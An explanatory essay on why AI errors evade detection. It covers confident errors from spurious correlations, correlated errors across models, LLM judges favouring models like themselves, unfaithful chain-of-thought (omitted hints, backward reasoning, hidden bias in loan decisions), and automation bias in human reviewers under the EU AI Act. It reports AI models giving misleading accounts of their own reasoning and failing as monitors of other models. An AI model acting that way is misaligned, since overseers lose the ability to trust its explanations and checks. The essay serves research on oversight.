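When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it often spreads its probability over many options, reports low confidence, or gives a different answer each time. Many programs for detecting false answers rely on these signs, so they work less well when a spurious correlation makes the model consistently favor the same wrong answer.

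In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20,000 invented people. Each had a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. The surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small GPT-2-like models on 50 short texts about each of 10,000 people, then asked for birthplaces. Half of the questions were about people from the training texts, and half used names that belonged to no one in the dataset, made by changing the middle name in an existing entry.

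Each detector had to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Some used the model's token probabilities or its attention over the text, and another was a probe on its activations. Several worked well when surnames carried no information, but most of them got much worse as $\rho$ rose towards 0.9. The same happened when the researchers continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, on similar profiles.

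Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose there are 100 possible cities. If $\rho = 0$, a model that has never met a person can do no better than give each city a probability of 1%, and ten sampled answers will almost certainly differ. If $\rho = 0.9$, the best guess has a probability of

$$0.9 + \frac{0.1}{100} = 0.901$$

and each other city has 0.1%. At a temperature of 0.5, the first figure rises to 99.99%, so ten sampled answers will nearly always be identical. The model knows no more about this person than before, but its guess now looks just like a remembered fact.

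A confidence of 90% would be reasonable if new people followed the same pattern, since nine in ten guesses would be right. Wang and colleagues count every answer about an invented person as false, so their test measures whether a detector can distinguish guesses from memories, not how often such guesses would be wrong about real people. The bias harms the one in ten people who don't fit the pattern, and the model is as confident about them as about everyone else.

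Wang and colleagues added "I don't know" answers to the fine-tuning data, but this didn't solve the problem. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models refused to answer questions about unknown people, and the worse they recalled facts about known ones. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models a tenth that size. Also, when the wording of a question was tied to its subject, a detector based on the text's predictability went from nearly perfect to very poor.

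Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified case with two kinds of input region. In the first kind, 99% of examples have the same label, either +1 or −1. In the second, noisy kind, both labels are equally common. The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first kind (or −0.98 if most labels are −1) and 0 in the second. A model that generalises well has to approach these averages on new inputs. If the size of its output is used as its confidence, any threshold between 0 and 0.98 will reject guesses in the noisy regions but accept all guesses in the others, including the wrong guesses about the 1% of exceptions.

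If a model only memorised its training examples, unknown inputs would be easy to detect, but the model would be useless on new inputs. In this setting, the learning that makes the model useful also causes its confident errors. The theorem is about kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network. It applies to networks only under the approximation for very wide networks that Fazla and Hashemi also used.

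Nobody can set the strength of the correlation for real models, so Wang and colleagues used co-occurrence in Wikipedia as a stand-in. They divided the number of articles that mention both the things in the question and those in the model's answer by the number that mention either. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models short factual questions ten times each. When co-occurrence was higher, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. They also ran the full set of detectors on the two smaller models, and the detectors did barely better than guessing when co-occurrence was highest.

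One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The phrase "computer scientist" co-occurs about eight times as strongly with the wrong society as with the right one.

Co-occurrence is only a proxy for spurious correlation. Two names may appear together in many articles because they really are connected, and a model should be more confident about well-documented facts, so the rise in confidence alone is not a sign of bias. The detectors' weaker performance is better evidence, because they had to separate right answers from wrong ones at the same level of co-occurrence. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the evidence is limited to self-rated confidence and repetition.

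*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. An error counts as self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the first wrong answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, other errors became much rarer as models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Asking again therefore fails to reveal a larger share of a large model's errors.

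The table shows the range of scores across four models and two sets of questions. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation between sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
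| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result in the first row was almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected the errors on the right for not varying. The other rows are more informative. Repeated errors were also harder to detect from the model's probabilities, its own judgement and a probe of its activations, though the probe remained fairly useful. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. Across model families, self-reported confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, and one DeepSeek model's average confidence was nearly the same for both.

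These signals are most useful as warnings. If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same error. Suppose a model consistently gives the right answer to 80% of questions, repeats the same wrong answer on 10%, and gives varying wrong answers on the other 10%. Then 80 of every 90 consistent answers are right. Getting the same answer a second time raises the user's justified confidence from 80% to 89%, but further repeats don't raise it any more.

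Rewording a question can reveal errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one tested rewording corrects from those that none corrects. An error in the second group might move to the first if the tester tried one more wording. When the answers differ, the user also needs another way to tell which is correct.

### Agreement between models

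As with the three programs that read hospital scans, a second opinion helps only as far as its errors are different. If each of three models is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of them. If the errors coincide completely, it is wrong on 10%. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that all three share a fault that makes them fail on the same 5% of questions, and that their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of questions.

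Unanimous answers would be even more misleading. With the shared fault, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 17 cases, compared with about once in 730 if the errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

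Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to a flawed test. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which can explain why models make the same mistakes. The overlap is no less of a problem for a user who relies on several models.

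Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It resembles Cohen's kappa, but uses the probabilities models give each option and subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy. More capable models' mistakes were also more similar by this measure.

They also found that models grading other models gave higher scores to those that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's free-text answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

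The loss from shared errors can be expressed as an effective number of votes. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, their average error rate varies as much as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would have only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case, and their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. These pairs were unusually ambiguous, though. The "correct" label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and on many pairs those people disagreed.

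Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a general test, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety test. One panel was made up of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A mixed panel added three Gemini models and five small open models to those three.

| Panel and test | Average accuracy of one model | Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority |
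| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three leading models, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Three leading models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel, RewardBench | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |
| Mixed panel, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

If their errors were independent, three models that are each right 92% of the time would be right about 98% of the time by majority vote. Their actual majority vote was only about one point better than a single model, and on the safety test it was worse. The mixed panel's errors were much less correlated, but its weaker members made more errors, so it did better on only one of the two tests. Hossain and colleagues could not explain why the leading models share so many errors. The overlap on RewardBench remained after they adjusted for how hard each question was for the open models. Shared training text is a plausible cause, since even image networks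 with different designs learn photos in much the same order.

Shared errors matter especially when many organisations use models for the same purpose. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but if many models underrate an applicant for the same bad reason, applying elsewhere won't help much.

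Other results are more encouraging. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a test of product descriptions, 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they did better than any one of them. Adding a model from another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors recurred as self-consistent errors in a larger Llama model. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues report, which counts only questions that both models got wrong. The Llama model probably got many of the Qwen model's missed questions right.

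Checking against a second model is a good way to find errors that only the first model makes, including those caused by chance in its training run. It is much less useful for finding a bias that both models learned from the same kind of text. The user knows to look further if the two disagree, but when they agree, a source that doesn't depend on a language model, such as an official register or a calculation, is a better check than a third model.

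It is probably also better not to show the second model the first one's conclusion. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models computer code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program. When a note falsely claimed that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Having the model verify each note separately before giving its verdict recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant. The notes came from a tool, not another language model, but a reviewer that reads "this has already been checked" is in a similar position.

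### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often treat this reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes three properties of such reasoning. It is faithful if its steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer, correct if the steps are right, and plausible if people find it convincing. Reasoning can have any of these properties without the others, so training that rewards convincing text can make it more plausible without making it more faithful.

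Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the question, such as "the answer is C", and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the hint was a cause, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews such experiments and reports that the hint was mentioned in about 25% of cases by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% by DeepSeek-R1. In one trigonometry problem, the hint was that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal calculations found that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would lead to that answer, while its written solution went forwards to the answer.

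Both models date from early 2025, and planted hints are artificial. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. But omissions also occur without a planted hint. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that leaned towards "yes" or "no" wrote contradictory justifications on realistic questions. For example, a model that leans towards "yes" might agree that one river is longer than another, then agree with the opposite when asked, giving a reasonable-sounding argument each time.

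A model can also give acceptable reasons for a biased decision about a person. When a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision, the model gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of cases. One possible cause is the training text, in which people who reject an application write about debts or missing experience and hardly ever give the applicant's name as a reason. A model that learns to produce typical reasons will therefore produce acceptable ones, whatever influenced its decision.

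Arcuschin and colleagues caution that a model that mentions sensitive factors more often may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one feature related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Such a claim needs testing as much as an answer that doesn't mention the applicant's background.

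Written reasoning is still useful. A reader can check its arithmetic and facts, and a false step is a reason to doubt the answer even if the step didn't influence it. An improper reason that the model states is worth taking seriously. Models also state many of their reasons. On the loan task, the search for hidden biases excluded about 97% of the candidate features for two related Qwen models because the models' reasoning already cited them. Writing out the reasoning may also reduce a bias without revealing it. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring gaps of 3 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 12 points in an earlier study of the same applications, and they link the difference to the written reasoning.

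The most reliable way to test an explanation is to edit the input, as in the paired tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method for unexpected answers to ordinary requests. A second model examines 30 answers to the same prompt, suggests what might have caused the odd behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts.

Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it really returns 2 to 11, so asking again would usually have produced the same mistake. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers. The original names caused the mistake by suggesting a range that the calculation didn't follow. In another case,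 a model converting code to the programming language MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same in other MATLAB tasks that the researchers tried, but never with R or JavaScript.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, and they treat the resulting explanations as uncertain because an answer can have several causes. When they applied the method to models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes would have been hard for a reader to predict from that reasoning.

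An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars, so a company that uses a model for important decisions could afford many of them. But the investigator needs access to the model and must be able to submit the same case dozens of times with small changes. A rejected loan applicant usually has only the decision and the reasons given for it.

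## How people check outputs, and where checking fails

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a biased model's errors. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. How much this protects applicants depends on how well reviewers notice errors when most outputs are right.

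### Accepting, overlooking and overruling

Psychologists count two kinds of reviewer error as automation bias. An error of commission is accepting wrong advice, as when a recruiter turns down an able applicant because the model scored her too low. A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking something the system didn't flag. For example, a recruiter who reads only the model's shortlist will miss able applicants who aren't on it.

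Some of people's deference to AI may be a tendency to defer to any adviser. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors given wrong advice on chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than doctors given correct advice. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to a colleague.

The opposite mistake is to overrule advice that was right. Suppose a system is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong outputs but spoils a share $f$ of the right ones. The error rate after review is

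$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

so review helps only if $ec > (1-e)f$. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the reviewer can spoil almost 9% of the right outputs before the review does more harm than good. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 40%, the limit is 0.4%, or one right output in about 250.

People overlook more when a task directs their attention elsewhere. In one experiment that Shin describes, researchers inserted a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and 83% of the radiologists searching the scan for small growths failed to report it. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

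AI systems can miss things for a similar reason. Shin gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. When told to report everything significant, the models mentioned the life-threatening finding nearly every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models were arguably just following instructions, but most patients would want a doctor given those instructions to still mention a collapsed lung. The study is a single-author preprint, and its cases came from templates.

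A system and the person checking it can miss the same things. If a system leaves out half of the dangerous findings in a set of scans, and a doctor who reads the scans independently misses 40% of them, both will miss 20% of the findings. If the doctor looks only at the areas the system flagged, both will miss 50%.

### When errors become rare

The share of outputs still wrong after review is the system's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses, not counting errors the reviewer introduces. The figures below are invented to show how reliability and checking can interact.

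| | Less reliable system | More reliable system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that are wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Outputs still wrong after review | 2% | 0.6% |
| Chance that a given error gets through | 20% | 60% |
| How often the reviewer finds an error | Once in 12 or 13 outputs | Once in 250 outputs |

The more reliable system is better overall, and would be even if the reviewer stopped checking, because only 1% of its outputs are wrong. But each remaining error is three times as likely to get past the reviewer, and the effect on particular people depends on where the errors occur.

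Suppose both systems process 10,000 applications. The less reliable one makes 1,000 errors, spread evenly across all kinds of applicants. The reviewer catches 800, which leaves 2% of each kind with a wrong result. The more reliable one makes 100 errors, all affecting the same group of 200 applicants. The reviewer catches 40, which leaves 30% of that group with a wrong result. Switching to the more reliable system therefore lowers the overall error rate after review from 2% to 0.6%, but makes this group's rate 15 times as high.

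Experiments on visual search support the idea that people miss a larger share of things that appear rarely. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The share of all pictures with a missed tool still fell, from 3.5% to 0.3%, much as in the invented example.

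These people were searching on their own, not checking a machine's output, and some of their misses may have been hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last response. Reviewers who can reopen a case might therefore do better than these figures suggest, if something prompts them to look again.

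### Two studies of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who knows that a model is usually right may start out believing that its current answer is right too. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of how well people judge such answers when they know little about the subject.

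In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, asked the chatbot GPT-3.5 about the question, and then gave a new estimate. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

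Participants were right on 55% of the questions before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. The chatbot's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting them all.

The chatbot's direct answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right (37.5%). By a rough calculation from the published counts, they must have been right on about 82% of the other questions to reach 71% overall, so they rejected about 18% of the chatbot's correct answers. Catching errors raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points, but rejecting correct answers lowered it by 13.

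People really caught the chatbot's error in 40 of the 72 successes, either by getting it to contradict itself or by working out the answer from several of its replies. Those 40 are 21% of its errors, and the method would fail against a model that is consistently wrong. In 20 of the other successes, the chatbot supported the correct option during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one earlier. A few others were slips, and in six the participant had learned nothing useful.

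Half of the participants first read two arguments from a language model, one for each option. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% without them). But participants who read them did clearly better on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments made people's stated probabilities somewhat less accurate. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

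The second study gave people more time and better sources. The participants were 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small trial of the task carefully. Each received 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer.

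The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned $15 extra for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to help a non-expert.

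After their research, participants, including those who earned the bonus, were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. For example, a person who finds that a rule of law cited in the answer exists may become surer of a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

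That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. GPT-4 may have failed on questions where online sources are also misleading, in which case even an impartial researcher would become more confident in the wrong answer. Testing this requires a comparison with people who research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, and the study included only ten of them. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

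Both models date from 2023. Current models would get more of these questions right, but participants would then have fewer errors to find and more reason to defer.

### Hiring with biased recommendations

In those studies, the model's errors followed no known pattern. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when the advice favours one group. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States chose job candidates with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI but that the researchers controlled.

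Each screen showed five candidates, and participants had four minutes to choose three for interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any scenario in which someone chose him. Every remaining choice therefore included two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers excluded more scenarios because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

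The moderate level of bias came from tests of three real language models that ranked similar CVs. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | System favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 49% |
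| Bias like that of real models | 74% | 75% |
| The same bias, reversed | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

The results for low-status jobs were similar. People's choices differed significantly from the recommendations only when the system recommended a single group, and even then the difference was small. Without recommendations, each candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the system recommended only white candidates, a white candidate's chance rose to 95% and a non-white candidate's fell to 55%.

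The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose a weaker candidate on a system's advice, but it does resemble close calls where a small bias decides between nearly equal applicants. Each participant also saw only one scenario at each level of bias, so nobody could have recognised the moderate bias as a pattern.

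Doubting the system only partly protected people from its influence. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without recommendations. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants gave their ratings after making their choices.

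### A bias that outlasts the system

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with a clear right answer. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, more dark than light cells meant disease, and for the other half, more light than dark cells did. A supposed AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

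In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it, a medium-sized effect (standardised difference 0.59). In the second, with 199 people recruited online, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned further than the others towards the AI's bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer.

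The third experiment, with 197 people, varied the order. The table shows the error rates on the samples the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without the AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

People who had just classified these samples correctly on their own began to follow the AI's wrong advice once it appeared. People who started with the AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. Noticing that the AI made errors was evidently not enough to prevent this, since about 81% of the participants did notice.

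Error rates varied between people by about as much as the average error rate itself, so some people probably followed the wrong advice nearly every time and others hardly ever. Those who started with the AI also made more errors as they gained experience with it. Vicente and Matute suggest fatigue, habit or growing trust as possible reasons.

The unassisted samples came in the same session as the assisted ones, so the experiments don't show how long an acquired bias lasts. Doctors with years of training might resist it better than people who learned an artificial task minutes earlier. If the bias lasts, correcting the model won't immediately correct its users' judgments, and their decisions could then become biased labels for the next model.

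### When reviewers do catch errors

Human review catches some errors. In the tissue experiments, people rejected 63% to 78% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The tasks and participants differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that people could see the evidence in the tissue task, whereas nobody could tell from a Lojban sentence whether the chatbot had translated it correctly.

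The reviewer's own knowledge also matters. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better than people working alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

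Correcting a model's answers only where a person already knows the right one works when people and models know different things. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 30% of all the questions, including half of those the model gets wrong. If the person accepts the model's answers to the rest, the two together are right 90% of the time, without the person finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

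Recchia and colleagues describe a larger review with similar results, in which Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The most useful reviewer for a systematic bias is someone who knows the kind of case it affects. Someone who speaks the dialect a comment is written in can more easily see that the comment is harmless than an annotator who shares the slant in the training labels. A generally competent reviewer may not have this advantage.

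### What the remedies achieve

Reviewers who decide before seeing the output should at least form an independent judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before relying on an AI. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations, although people liked the most effective designs least.

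However, people sometimes change their independent judgements after seeing the advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a set of faces looked happier or sadder, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study also gave an estimate before talking to the chatbot, and their average confidence in the answer it favoured still rose from 53% to 81%. But recording the first decision also lets an employer measure later how often the advice turned right decisions into wrong ones.

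Some indirect evidence supports making outputs easier to check. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied less on AI when tasks were easy. But the tissue samples were easy to check too, and people still accepted a fifth to a third of the wrong advice. Giving people more material doesn't necessarily make checking easier. GPT-4's lists of points to research gave people more to read without improving their accuracy. A useful aid would let the reviewer test the decisive claim directly, for example by showing the income on a payslip beside the figure in the model's summary.

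Warnings are easy to give and have been tested more directly. Vicente and Matute (2026) gave 175 students the tissue task with different descriptions of the same AI (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*).

| Description of the AI | Errors on wrong advice | Errors on such samples after the AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
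| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

The pattern is encouraging, but the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. So the experiment doesn't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. The warnings didn't make people noticeably less accurate on samples where the advice was right.

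Two further experiments, with 198 and 243 people, tested a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased. The warning reduced the influence of the bias, but in the last experiment, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

The students who got no information estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. People can evidently know roughly how often a system fails without knowing when to distrust it. Warning the students about the particular samples it got wrong would probably have worked better, but someone must first find the pattern in the errors, usually with subgroup or paired-input tests.

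The evidence is weaker for training that targets reviewers' own prejudices. The University of Washington reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. But the published paper describes the 13% only as a trend, and no individual comparison was significant. The effect of taking the test first varied with the status of the job, not with the AI's recommendations, so this result isn't evidence that the test helps people resist biased advice.

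Reviewing many outputs together can reveal a bias that doesn't show in single cases, though the argument for this relies more on arithmetic than on experiments. In the hiring study, the moderately biased system favoured white candidates in 74% of scenarios for high-status jobs. An auditor with records of about 32 such scenarios would have had an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level.

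Real applicants aren't equally qualified, so an employer would need many more cases or a paired test. The records must also include the applicants the system rejected and, where the law allows, the groups they belong to. The auditor should look at the reviewers' final decisions as well as the system's advice, because the reviewers may have corrected the bias or passed it on.

### What Article 14 requires of human overseers

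The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

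- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect and deal with unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act explicitly calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

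These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

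It is easy to give people the power to reverse an output, but participants in all these experiments could reject the advice and often didn't. People can also be made aware of automation bias, and the warning experiments suggest that this helps somewhat. But for this bias, Article 14 requires only awareness, and many people who noticed the AI's errors still followed its advice.

Detecting unexpected performance is the hardest part of checking outputs. A recruiter who reads applications one at a time can notice an absurd score, but has almost no chance of detecting a moderate bias between similar candidates. Understanding the system's limits also requires information that the recruiter's employer may not have. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company building a hiring tool on another developer's language model may lack the technical details it needs to show that the tool complies.

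An overseer could plausibly meet these requirements if given subgroup results, records of past decisions, enough time and the authority to suspend the system. The experiments give little reason to think that someone who only approves or rejects individual outputs could. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision, so an employer could appoint either kind of reviewer and claim to have human oversight.
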